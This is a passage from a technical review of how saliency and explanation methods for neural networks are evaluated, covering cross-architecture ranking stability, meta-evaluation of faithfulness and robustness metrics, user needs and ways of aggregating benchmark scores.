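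Grad-CAM++ failed on a different network, ViT-B/16. Its Max-Sensitivity was 17.18 there, compared with 0.19 on ResNet-50, and its Pointing Game score fell to 0.49. The method weights each location by a fraction containing second and third derivatives of the class score, and Nishankar and colleagues argue that attention across the whole image can bring the denominator close to zero. When they repeated the test on 100 images, the median Max-Sensitivity was 2.0 but the worst image reached 523, as one would expect if the denominator were occasionally tiny. On Swin-B, which uses small attention windows, Grad-CAM++ was as stable as Grad-CAM.

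### Which tests separated the methods?

Nishankar and colleagues used the Friedman test to check whether some methods consistently did better than others. The test ranks the 11 methods on each network and averages each method's ranks over the eight networks. If the methods were equally good, all the averages would be close to 6. The statistic $\chi^2$ grows as the averages move apart.

It also gives the average rank correlation between pairs of networks, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. With $k$ methods and $N$ networks,

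$$\bar{r} = \frac{\chi^2/(k-1) - 1}{N-1}$$

Nishankar and colleagues report this correlation only for the Pointing Game, where it is 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48). The formula reproduces that figure and gives the others.

| Test | $\chi^2$ | p-value | p-value corrected for five tests | Average rank correlation between networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness | 61.6 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.74 |
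| Max-Sensitivity | 36.8 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.38 |
| Pointing Game | 34.6 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.35 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 22.9 | 0.011 | 0.055 | 0.18 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 8.6 | 0.57 | 1.00 | −0.02 |

Faithfulness Correlation did not separate the methods. A method's rank on one network gave no indication of its rank on another. The methods' average scores ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085, while the scores for single images had a standard deviation of about 0.23. One likely reason is that each random change replaced just 224 of 50,176 pixels (0.4%), which seldom changes the output much. The result applies to these settings, and the Friedman test detects only differences that recur across networks, so it does not rule out a real difference between two methods on a single network.

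Even the significant results separate few methods. The follow-up comparison counted a difference as reliable only if two average ranks were at least 5.34 places apart, about half the scale. In the Pointing Game, SmoothGrad had the best average rank, 2.94, but was reliably better than only the vanilla gradient and input × gradient. In Max-Sensitivity, RISE was reliably better than only LIME and Expected Gradients. There is strong evidence that the methods differ, but much weaker evidence for the order of most of them.

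### Do rankings carry over between architectures?

Klein and colleagues write that rankings typically generalize well across datasets and architectures. Nishankar and colleagues write that it is "empirically false" to assume that a method that does well on convolutional networks will also do well on transformers. Their results differ less than these conclusions suggest.

The LATEC paper gives separate image rankings for convolutional networks and transformers, so we can calculate rank correlations for the 14 methods that run on both. The table also gives the correlations without LRP and the three class activation methods, which Klein and colleagues single out as exceptions.

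| Criterion | LATEC, all 14 methods | LATEC, without the four exceptions | Nishankar and colleagues, average between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.18 and −0.02 |
| Robustness | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Complexity | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Localization | not tested | not tested | 0.35 |

The two comparisons give almost the same figure for robustness, 0.35 and 0.38. LATEC's own data therefore support the claim that most methods keep their place and a few move a long way, but not the broader claim that rankings transfer well. For image robustness, Grad-CAM++ fell from joint fourth of 14 on the convolutional networks to joint 15th of 17 on the transformer, which matches its failure on ViT-B/16.

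The same few methods account for much of the instability in the newer study. If we leave out Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ and rank the other nine methods again, the average correlation for the Pointing Game rises from 0.35 to about 0.60. Removing the methods whose ranks change most will always raise the correlation, so neither the 0.60 nor the 0.90 is an independent estimate of how well rankings transfer. But two teams using different tests traced the problem to the same family of methods. A plausible explanation is that class activation methods depend on the layout of one layer, and that layout differs between architectures.

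The choice of networks explains another part of the disagreement. LATEC's image networks are two convolutional networks and one plain vision transformer. In the study by Nishankar and colleagues, the rank correlation in the Pointing Game was 0.48 between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, the two networks closest to LATEC's, but only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. None of LATEC's image networks uses linear attention, so LATEC could not have detected a failure specific to it.

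Averaging matters most for faithfulness. LATEC's 0.72 comes from comparing rankings built from 11 metrics and three datasets, so errors in one metric partly cancel out. The 0.18 and −0.02 each come from comparing single networks on one metric and one dataset. Averaging makes rankings more stable, but it can hide a failure that shows up in only one kind of test. Since LATEC has no localization test, Grad-CAM's tendency to highlight the wrong part of the image could affect its LATEC rank only indirectly.

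A user can therefore reasonably start from an older ranking of gradient methods, but should test Grad-CAM and its relatives again on each new architecture. Klein and colleagues suggest averaging the maps from several layers to make class activation methods more dependable, though this makes the maps less precise. Nishankar and colleagues used one layer per network, so their results don't show whether averaging would have prevented the collapse on EfficientViT.

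### The same metrics in both comparisons

Both studies used Max-Sensitivity and sparseness, and they tested eight of the same saliency methods on Max-Sensitivity. The rank correlation between LATEC's order for images and the order in Nishankar and colleagues is 0.05 on ResNet-50 and 0.14 on ViT-B/16, so the two orders are almost unrelated. Among these eight methods, integrated gradients was the most stable in LATEC but fourth on ResNet-50 in Nishankar and colleagues, while Grad-CAM++ was seventh in LATEC and first on ResNet-50.

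Expected Gradients' ranking on sparseness differs just as sharply between studies. Its image maps were the least sparse of all 17 methods in LATEC, but in the newer study they tied for third most sparse of 11 on ResNet-50.

LATEC's ranks combine three networks and three datasets, which explains some of the difference. The treatment of the maps may explain more of it. Klein and colleagues keep only positive scores, whereas Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values, so a strongly negative pixel counts as zero in the first study and as important in the second. LATEC also used 10 altered inputs per image, while the newer study used three. For Expected Gradients, the method's settings may also contribute, since Klein and colleagues found that changing the amount of noise it adds significantly altered its robustness and complexity.

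The software can matter as much as any of these. When Nishankar and colleagues repeated the Max-Sensitivity test for Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 with their own code and 100 images, the average score fell from 1.94 to 0.27. They attribute the change to the implementation and the layer it uses. With the second score, Grad-CAM would have ranked third of the 13 methods on that network instead of ninth.

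## Are the tests good enough to share?

A bad test in a shared suite would make every comparison wrong in the same way, with no results from other tests to contradict it, whereas a bad test used in only one paper misleads only that paper's readers. This risk is realistic. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) checked four widely used faithfulness metrics, including infidelity and Faithfulness Correlation, and concluded that none was reliable enough for real use.

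Researchers call this kind of work meta-evaluation because it evaluates the tests themselves. It checks whether a test is reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results, and valid, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. A test must be reliable to be valid, but a reliable test can still be invalid, like a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high.

### Unrealistic inputs from feature removal

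Replacing pixels can produce an image unlike anything the network was trained on, so a fall in the output doesn't prove that the replaced pixels mattered. ROAR avoids this problem by retraining the network on the altered images, but it therefore tests a different network from the original.

The replacement can also fail to remove the information. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, ran a variant of the deletion test on all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They compared four saliency methods with an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. When they removed the least salient pixels first and counted a slow decline as good, the edge detector scored among the best. The edge detector assigns low saliency to large patches of even colour, and replacing those patches with the dataset's average colour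 changes little. The same replacement along an edge only lowers the contrast, so the edge stays visible. The methods that did well in this order did badly when the most salient pixels were removed first.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tried to measure the damage using decision trees. A decision tree predicts through a series of yes-or-no checks, each on a single pixel, so the path through the tree shows which pixels it used. They trained trees on two sets of 52,000 synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses. One set had black backgrounds, where blacking out a shape leaves a normal-looking image, and the other had photographs of textures, where it leaves an obvious hole. They then built a map from the pixels on each path and scored it with the four metrics. Because these maps show the pixels the tree actually used, they should get perfect scores, but even the best result was 30% off.

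Not all of that 30% is necessarily the metrics' fault. The path shows which pixels the tree used, but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues had to choose how much credit each one deserved, and they used a measure of how well each question sorts the training data. Infidelity, by contrast, requires scores that predict changes in the output. For some trees no map can do that. Suppose a tree outputs 10 if two pixels both equal 1, and 0 otherwise. Setting either pixel to zero lowers the output by 10, and so does setting both. A map with scores $M_1$ and $M_2$ would need

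$$M_1 = 10, \qquad M_2 = 10, \qquad M_1 + M_2 = 10,$$

which is impossible. If the three changes are equally likely, the best map gives each pixel 6.67 and has an infidelity of 11.1. A result other than zero therefore doesn't prove that the metric is wrong, although Miró-Nicolau and colleagues treat it as proof. Their finding is better evidence that the metrics and the map define importance differently.

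### Faults of the model that count against the method

A saliency map may rightly change when the model's output does, but the method still scores worse for it on Max-Sensitivity and similar tests. A fragile network's output can easily change. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel to copies of an image, and the network misclassified about half of them. With a maximum of 0.06, it misclassified 85%.

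Their alternative, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), compares maps only for images that the network itself scores alike:

$$\text{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\,\|M(x) - M(\tilde x)\|, \quad |F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta, \quad \|x - \tilde x\| \le \rho$$

Here $F_y$ is the logit of the predicted class, and a lower OSR is better. Kiourti and colleagues find suitable images $\tilde x$ by training a small image generator for every input, which takes 46 seconds to about three minutes.

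The test used three networks, each trained twice, once properly and once for only one or two passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, for example, the two versions reached accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9%. An older sensitivity metric ranked the saliency methods differently on the two versions. Integrated gradients moved from last place to fourth on CIFAR-10, and Guided Backpropagation fell from third to last on chest X-rays. OSR ranked the methods in the same order on both versions of each network.

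This shows that the older ranking depends on how well the network is trained, but not that OSR's ranking is right, because a constant map would get a perfect OSR on any network. OSR can also penalise a correct map. For $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, the inputs $(2, 1.9)$ and $(1.9, 2)$ are close together and both give 2, but the output depends on $x_1$ at the first and on $x_2$ at the second. The gradient correctly changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, and OSR counts the change as instability. In addition, the generator's training formula, as printed, has no penalty once the logit has fallen by $\delta$ or more, so it doesn't enforce the limit in the definition.

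Whether a robustness ranking should be independent of the model is also debatable. Elangovan and Ting concluded from their X-ray experiments that stability is a property of the model and method together. A user who wants dependable maps for one network needs to know how stable that combination is, whichever part causes any instability. OSR suits a developer who wants to know whether the method itself needs fixing.

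Localization tests have the same weakness. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) arrange four photographs in a square, two of the class to be explained and two of other classes, and check whether the map's positive scores fall on the two photographs of that class. The maps scored well with tabby cats and sports cars, but much worse with Bernese and Greater Swiss Mountain Dogs, which look alike. If a network recognises both breeds by the same coat pattern, a correct map should highlight all four photographs, and it would get a bad score. Fresz and colleagues therefore advise reading the scores together with the network's accuracy.

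Weight randomization has a less obvious version of the problem when the evaluator randomizes one layer at a time. Suppose a block of the network computes $h(x) = x + g(x)$ and later layers ignore $g$'s contribution. Randomizing the weights of $g$ then changes neither the output nor a correct saliency map, but the test counts the unchanged map as a failure. This example is not evidence that the fault is common in trained networks, only that it is possible. An evaluator can guard against it by measuring how much the output changes and excluding layers whose randomization makes no difference. Randomizing the whole network, as Adebayo and colleagues also did, makes the problem much less likely.

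### How consistent are the rankings?

Psychologists also have to judge tests without knowing the right answers, and Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their methods. They treated each image as a rater who ranks the saliency methods, and measured the raters' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. If every image gives the same ranking, $\alpha$ is 1, and if the rankings are random it is about 0. Psychologists often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. For the four saliency methods without the edge detector, the results after 100 removal steps were far lower, as were those for Faithfulness Estimate:

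| Test | $\alpha$, average colour as replacement | $\alpha$, random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Remove most salient pixels first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Remove least salient pixels first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Including the edge detector raised the highest value to 0.48, because its rank was more consistent than the real methods' ranks. Tomsett and colleagues stress that these figures come from one small network and illustrate what can go wrong.

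A low $\alpha$ is bad news for someone who wants to know which method gives the best map of one X-ray. It is less serious for a suite that averages over many images. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use for the reliability of an average of $n$ raters, gives a rough idea:

$$\alpha_n = \frac{n\alpha}{1 + (n-1)\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.13$ and 100 images, the average ranking has a reliability of about 0.94. With $\alpha = 0.04$, it is still about 0.81. A suite can therefore rank methods consistently on average even if the ranking for any single image is close to random, provided that new images resemble the old ones.

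The photograph mosaics gave more consistent rankings. Fresz and colleagues applied eight saliency methods to 10,000 mosaics from ImageNet, and the share of positive scores on the correct photographs had an $\alpha$ of 0.71 with ResNet-50. With VGG11, a smaller network, no value for this metric exceeded 0.6. But Fresz and colleagues point out that a map with all its weight on one pixel of a correct photograph would get perfect scores and tell the user almost nothing, so reliability alone doesn't make a test good enough to share.

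Consistency also depends on the data. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) evaluated uncertainty attributions, which score how much each feature contributes to a model's uncertainty rather than to its prediction. One of their eight metrics is a kind of deletion test in which uncertainty should fall as the evaluator removes the top features. This metric's average rank correlation between samples was 0.85 on a table of wine measurements but only 0.26 on images of handwritten digits. Schiller and colleagues suspect that removing features makes a digit look unfamiliar, which itself adds uncertainty.

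### Metrics that disagree and metrics that repeat each other

Some disagreement would remain even with perfect measurements. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that three established criteria can each reverse another's ranking of the same two explanations. Two of these criteria, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, apply to a set of words $R$ picked out as important. Sufficiency (not the LATEC metric of the same name) is the fall in the output when only $R$ remains, and should be low. Comprehensiveness is the fall when $R$ is removed, and should be high.

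Suppose a classifier of film reviews adds 0.6 to its output if a review contains "superb", "excellent" or both, and 0.3 if it contains "funny". A review with all three words gets 0.9.

| Word picked out | Output with only this word | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Output without this word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| "funny" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

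Sufficiency ranks "superb" higher because it supports the verdict best on its own, while comprehensiveness ranks "funny" higher because "excellent" can replace "superb" but no other word can replace "funny". Neither result is an error. If each word added a fixed amount, the two scores would always sum to the same total and the rankings would match, so the conflict comes entirely from the overlap between words. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithfulness" leaves open what the explanation claims, which altered inputs are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results. Suite designers have to make these choices openly, and different uses may justify different ones.

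Other disagreements are harder to excuse. In the removal tests of Tomsett and colleagues, a good map should score high when the evaluator removes the most salient pixels first and low when the evaluator removes the least salient first, so the two scores should be negatively correlated across images. Every correlation was positive, from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. A likely reason is that some images lose their class easily whichever pixels the evaluator removes. Both tests would then partly measure the fragility of the image.

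At the other extreme, some metrics duplicate each other. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) ran 14 metrics on nine saliency methods and three dummy maps, using 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. It calls two metrics potentially redundant if Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation, exceeds 0.9. Twelve maps form 66 pairs, so two such metrics order at most three pairs differently.

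Sparseness and an entropy-based complexity metric ranked the methods similarly, with a $\tau$ between 0.94 and 1.00 in all three combinations of network and dataset. For Max-Sensitivity and its average-based variant, $\tau$ was 0.91 and 1.00 on ImageNet and 0.88 on CIFAR-10. No two faithfulness metrics correlated significantly in all three combinations. The replacement value also affected the rankings. For Pixel Flipping, some pairs of replacement values gave rankings that barely agreed, with a $\tau$ below 0.2.

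You can sometimes spot redundant metrics from their formulas. Fresz and colleagues propose seven metrics for their mosaics, all calculated from the same four totals: the positive and negative scores on the correct and incorrect photographs. Sensitivity and the false-negative rate always sum to 1, and so do specificity and the false-positive rate. A suite that averaged all seven metrics would count some results twice.

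A low correlation doesn't prove that a metric adds information, however, because a metric that produces noise also tends to be uncorrelated with other metrics. Schiller and colleagues propose two metrics for whether a rise in uncertainty shows up in the right features. On the wine data, the correlation between the two stayed within 0.11 of zero, which they take as a sign that the metrics complement each other. They may be right about the wine data, but on the digits, one of the two metrics gave rankings that barely repeated from image to image (0.025).

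### Dummy maps and deliberate damage

A simple way to check a test is to run it on saliency maps that are known to be useless. Stassin and colleagues used a random map, an edge detector and a blob in the middle of the image. No faithfulness metric ranked all three low on every network and dataset. Pixel Flipping ranked the random map well on ResNet-50. One metric ranked the blob first on one dataset and last on the other.

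The random map is the cleanest of the three controls because it has no systematic reason to cover the pixels that the network used. A central blob may cover them because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, and an edge detector can find some of them by accident. Either could therefore beat a weak saliency method without the test being at fault.

For randomization tests, though, the random map is the wrong control. It changes on every run, so it appears highly sensitive to new weights, and Stassin and colleagues found that it ranked undeservedly well. Running each method twice on the unchanged network addresses this problem. If the map differs as much between those two runs as it does after randomization, the new weights don't explain the change.

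A control also makes a modest score easier to interpret. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports faithfulness rank correlations of 0.63 and 0.71 on house prices, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine data. Random scores got about zero, so the explanations carry information even on the wine data.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026) went further in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* and damaged real explanations by known amounts. Their own metric is based on the idea that a good explanation should let a reader rebuild the model's predictions. For SHAP and LIME, they average each feature's scores within 20 ranges of its value, which gives one curve per feature. They predict the output for a new input by reading a score off each curve and adding the scores, fitting only the overall level. The metric is the $R^2$ of these predictions on unseen data, where 1 is perfect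 and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

They first checked that the metric reacts when they destroy the explanation by shuffling each curve, which keeps its values but attaches them to the wrong feature values. On 13 real datasets, this lowered the average $R^2$ from 0.80 to −0.42 for SHAP and from 0.54 to −0.22 for LIME. They then compared six metrics on explanations with increasing amounts of noise, measured in multiples of each curve's spread. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the intact explanation scored better, where guessing would give 0.5.

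| Metric | Noise of 0.5 | Noise of 2 | Shuffled curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Rebuilt predictions | 0.932 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Max-Sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

Infidelity works well under heavy noise, but it usually rated the shuffled explanation better than the intact one. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that infidelity mainly tests the size of the scores, which shuffling preserves. Sparseness and complexity were wrong more than half the time at every level. Neither was meant to measure faithfulness, so the result doesn't show a fault in their formulas, but it is a strong reason to leave them out of an overall quality score.

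Max-Sensitivity's good result needs more caution because it depends on how the explanations were damaged. Noise and shuffling make the curves jagged, so neighbouring inputs get more different scores and Max-Sensitivity worsens. Flattening every curve to zero would destroy the explanation just as thoroughly but make Max-Sensitivity perfect. A fair check should include kinds of damage that make a map smoother and sparser as well as noisier. The experiment also used only tabular data. Its method of rebuilding predictions would be hard to transfer to photographs, where the effect of a pixel's brightness depends on its surroundings.

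### Why bad tests are a reason for a shared grid

These findings partly support the objection, because several popular tests would mislead everyone if a suite adopted them unchecked. But keeping the tests scattered across papers doesn't prevent that harm. Researchers already use deletion, infidelity and sparseness, and when each appears in a different paper with different methods, nobody can see that two of them duplicate each other or that one contradicts the rest.

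Finding out whether the tests are good enough requires running many of them on the same maps. Stassin and colleagues could calculate the overlap between metrics only because they had run all 14 on the same 12 kinds of map. Both LATEC's finding that faithfulness metrics often agree no better than chance and Nishankar and colleagues' finding that Faithfulness Correlation failed to separate their methods came from running nearly every combination of test and map. Storing the maps also makes a suite's mistakes easier to correct, because the maintainers can drop or repair a test and rescore the old maps without recomputing them.

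A grid still cannot show which of two conflicting tests is right, and agreement between tests can be misleading. Sparseness and complexity agreed almost perfectly in one study, but both gave better scores to damaged explanations in another. Tests of the tests can conflict too. According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, Tomsett and colleagues judged a pixel-removal metric unreliable, while a later meta-evaluation of ten faithfulness metrics ranked Pixel Flipping, a similar metric, first. A suite therefore needs checks with a known answer as well as comparisons between tests.

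### Entry conditions for a test

The evidence suggests four conditions that a test should meet before it counts towards a ranking.

1. **It beats a random-map control.** Maps from at least some established methods should score clearly better than random maps on the same model and images. The suite should publish the control's score next to the others. For randomization tests, the control is a second run on the unchanged network.
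2. **It repeats reliably.** The ranking should stay much the same when the evaluator draws new random changes or uses a different half of the images. If it depends on the replacement value, the suite should show the results for several values separately, because an average would hide the conflict.
3. **It reacts to deliberately damaged maps.** The score should worsen as the damage grows, including when the evaluator shuffles the scores and keeps their sizes. Infidelity, with the settings that Selbæk and Hammer used, would fail here.
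4. **It adds information.** If a new test orders the methods almost exactly as an existing one does, on several models and datasets, the suite needs only one of them.

The second condition has to come before the fourth. If two tests measure the same thing with reliabilities $r_1$ and $r_2$, their scores correlate at only about $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$. Two tests with reliabilities of 0.25 would correlate at 0.25 and look like separate sources of information, even though both are noisy measures of one property.

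The conditions apply to the whole test, including its settings, model and data, not just the metric. Faithfulness Correlation detected nearly every damaged explanation when Selbæk and Hammer replaced 30% of the features in a table, but it could not distinguish between 11 saliency methods when 0.4% of the pixels in a photograph were replaced. Passing the checks on one kind of data therefore does not show that a test will work on another, and the maintainers should repeat the checks when they add a new architecture.

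Robustness and complexity tests need separate treatment because a useless map can earn a perfect score on either. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different metrics and reporting where they disagree. A suite should also give a method credit for these two properties only after it has beaten the random map on faithfulness.

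## Should a shared suite name one best method?

Once a suite has working tests, its maintainers have to decide how to present the results. A single overall ranking is easy to use, but the best method often depends on the property being tested. In the comparison by Nishankar and colleagues, SmoothGrad did best on the Pointing Game, RISE on Max-Sensitivity and LIME on sparseness.

### Required properties or trade-offs?

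Some researchers hold that every saliency method must have certain properties, so a suite can rank methods by how well they meet these requirements. A map that doesn't depend on the model cannot explain the model, whatever the user wants it for. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider faithfulness necessary in most cases, but not, for example, when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output.

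A ranking can also give researchers a common goal. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, criticise current explanation benchmarks but point out that lowering the error rate on ImageNet took real advances in computer vision. Moshkovitz and colleagues think explanation research lacks such a clear signal of progress.

Others see saliency methods as tools with different strengths. Boggust and colleagues argue that no map can describe a model completely, since a complete description would be something like a printout of all its weights. Every method therefore leaves something out, and the user's purpose determines which omissions matter. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) contrasts an engineer who needs faithful explanations to debug a model with a layperson using a decision aid, who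 might accept a less faithful explanation if it is shorter. Some properties also conflict, as stability and faithfulness do when the model's own decisions are unstable. On this view, a suite should report a separate result for each property and let users weigh them.

The two positions partly agree. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that faithfulness is rarely sufficient, and they don't advocate a single universal benchmark. They want researchers to check whether properties such as stability and sparsity help people with a given task, instead of assuming that more is better. The layperson in the example by Liao and colleagues gives up only some faithfulness, which is compatible with a minimum standard for it. The two positions still differ on which properties need a minimum and how to compare methods that meet it.

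### What nine users wanted

Boggust and colleagues interviewed three machine-learning researchers, three developers of saliency methods, a consultant, a computational biologist and a radiologist. They recruited four from their own professional network and five through an open call. Everyone except the radiologist had used saliency methods. All eight users had chosen methods that were popular in earlier work, and two also mentioned ease of implementation. The users rarely considered how the algorithms differed, and many were unsure whether their method suited the task.

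A newer survey found similar habits. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners how they had chosen an explanation method. The survey covered methods of any kind, and respondents could give several reasons. The most common was ease of implementation or good documentation (53%), followed by popularity (47%) and rigorous research backing (29%).

In the interviews, Boggust and colleagues explained the attributes on their saliency cards and asked how important each one was. The table counts the answers for the five attributes that existing tests measure. The radiologist discussed only the last two attributes.

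| Attribute | Essential | Nice to have | Unimportant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input sensitivity | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Label sensitivity | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Model sensitivity | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimality | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Perceptual correspondence | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The clearest conflict was over minimality. The biologist needed minimal maps because the inputs were long chains of amino acids, and colleagues might otherwise have to examine hundreds of amino acids. One developer rejected minimal maps, fearing that they would show just enough features to explain the prediction and hide others that the model had wrongly learned to use. The radiologist was used to noise in medical images and accepted noisy maps. MIT News' *New tool helps people choose the right method for evaluating AI models* reports that this surprised the interviewers, since researchers often expect clinicians to want sharp maps.

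They also disagreed about whether maps should vary between runs. The radiologist wanted a method that always gives the same map for the same image, because small differences could affect a diagnosis. Another developer was interested in methods whose maps do vary, since the variation might reveal several reasons for one prediction.

Boggust told MIT News that no two participants had the same priorities, even in the same role. But with $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ ways to sort ten attributes into three groups, even people who mostly agree will rarely give identical answers. The table also shows some agreement. Nobody called label sensitivity unimportant, and only the biologist called model sensitivity unimportant. These two attributes are good candidates for a common minimum, yet most of the 25 methods in the *Saliency Cards* grid have no results for either.

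The biologist's answer doesn't rule out requiring a minimum level of model sensitivity. Boggust and colleagues suggest that users can do without model sensitivity if they never compare models. But weight randomization also checks whether a map reflects the trained model at all, which matters even to someone who has only one model.

One clear disagreement is enough to show that users' needs conflict, but nine interviews cannot show how common each need is. Even a random sample of nine would have a 39% chance ($0.9^9$) of missing a need shared by 10% of users, and this sample was not random. One radiologist, who had never used a saliency method, cannot represent the profession. The interviewers also explained the attributes before the participants described what they wanted. The study didn't measure whether participants worked better with the maps they preferred.

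### Three averages, three winners

When needs conflict, the overall winner depends on how the suite combines the properties, as in LATEC's image results. The table gives three of the leading methods' average ranks among 17 methods, where lower is better. The last three rows combine the criteria in different ways.

| | Expected Gradients | DeepLIFT SHAP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (11 metrics) | 5.9 | 4.8 | 7.5 |
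| Robustness (6 metrics) | 4.2 | 7.7 | 9.3 |
| Complexity (3 metrics) | 17.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Average of faithfulness and robustness | **5.0** | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| Average of all three criteria | 9.0 | 6.5 | **6.3** |
| Average of all 20 metrics | 7.1 | **6.0** | 7.2 |

Each method in bold ranks first among all 17 under that rule. Expected Gradients ranks first if the suite leaves out complexity. DeepLIFT is first if each criterion counts for a third of the score. DeepLIFT SHAP is first if each metric counts equally, because more than half of the metrics measure faithfulness.

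We can also work out how much weight complexity needs to change the winner. Suppose complexity has weight $w$, and faithfulness and robustness share the rest equally. If $F$, $R$ and $C$ are a method's average ranks for the three criteria, its overall score is

$$(1-w)\,\frac{F + R}{2} + w\,C$$

This gives $5.04 + 11.96w$ for Expected Gradients and $6.24 + 0.76w$ for DeepLIFT SHAP. The two are equal at $w = 0.11$, so Expected Gradients leads only if complexity gets less than 11% of the weight. DeepLIFT SHAP leads from 11% to 30%, DeepLIFT from 30% to 77%, and LRP above 77%.

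Klein and colleagues distrust the complexity metrics, which is a good reason to set their weight $w$ to zero. But if a suite included complexity for balance, even a modest weight would be enough to drop Expected Gradients from first place. Klein and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting each criterion separately.

### What each way of combining results hides

The Max-Sensitivity scores that Nishankar and colleagues measured on Swin-B show what happens when a suite rescales scores or turns them into ranks. These are five of the 11 methods:

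| Method | Max-Sensitivity (lower is better) | Rescaled from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.204 | 0.000 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.206 | 0.000 | 2 |
| RISE | 0.273 | 0.001 | 3 |
| LIME | 1.896 | 0.023 | 10 |
| VarGrad | 73.493 | 1.000 | 11 |

**Mean of normalized scores.** VarGrad's score is so extreme that the other ten methods all fall within the best 2.3% of the scale. When the suite averages this test with others, the test hardly affects the order of those ten, even though LIME's maps changed about nine times as much as Grad-CAM's. Nishankar and colleagues attribute VarGrad's score to a handful of images, so a few bad maps from one method can determine how much a test counts for all the others. A reader who sees only the final average cannot tell this has happened.

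**Mean rank.** Ranks prevent this squeezing, but they put Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, which are practically tied, as far apart as LIME and VarGrad. The result also depends on which other methods are in the suite. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ ranks first on Max-Sensitivity and second on Faithfulness Estimate, while Grad-CAM ranks third and first, so Grad-CAM++ has the better mean rank, 1.5 against 2.0. If we remove SmoothGrad, which ranks second on Max-Sensitivity, the two tie at 1.5, even though neither method's scores have changed.

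If a suite sets minimum standards that each method passes or fails, a method cannot make up for a serious failure by doing well elsewhere, but all methods above the threshold look the same. If the threshold for the Pointing Game were the chance level of 0.61, Grad-CAM would fail on EfficientViT-B2 with 0.55, while input × gradient would pass with 0.64 and SmoothGrad with 0.92. Both would be reported as passes, although input × gradient's score may be little more than luck and SmoothGrad's is strong.

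**User-set weights.** Weights make the user's priorities explicit, but they can look more precise than those priorities are. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44% of respondents said it was a challenge not to know how to check an explanation's quality. Those respondents would probably struggle to decide whether complexity should get a weight of 10% or 30%. A developer could also pick the weights after seeing the results. A suite can reduce both problems by publishing the range of weights over which each method leads, as we did for LATEC.

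One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every test and better on at least one. Comparing methods this way requires no weights or common scale, but it leaves most pairs unranked. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM beat the vanilla gradient on all five main tests, but by the rounded scores, one method dominates the other in only eight of the 55 pairs. The number rises to 29 if we leave out Faithfulness Correlation, which did not separate the methods, and sparseness, which Nishankar and colleagues treat as a description rather than a measure of quality. A single noisy or irrelevant test can therefore prevent a clearly better method from dominating. In LATEC's image results, DeepLIFT SHAP ranks above Kernel SHAP on 19 of 20 metrics but doesn't dominate it, because Kernel SHAP does better on one robustness metric.

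Minimum standards and profiles work best together. A suite could first exclude methods whose maps score no better than random maps on faithfulness or don't change when the model does, then publish the remaining methods' scores on each test, with margins of error, and point out any dominated methods. This would let the biologist and the radiologist choose different methods while protecting both from maps that don't reflect the model.

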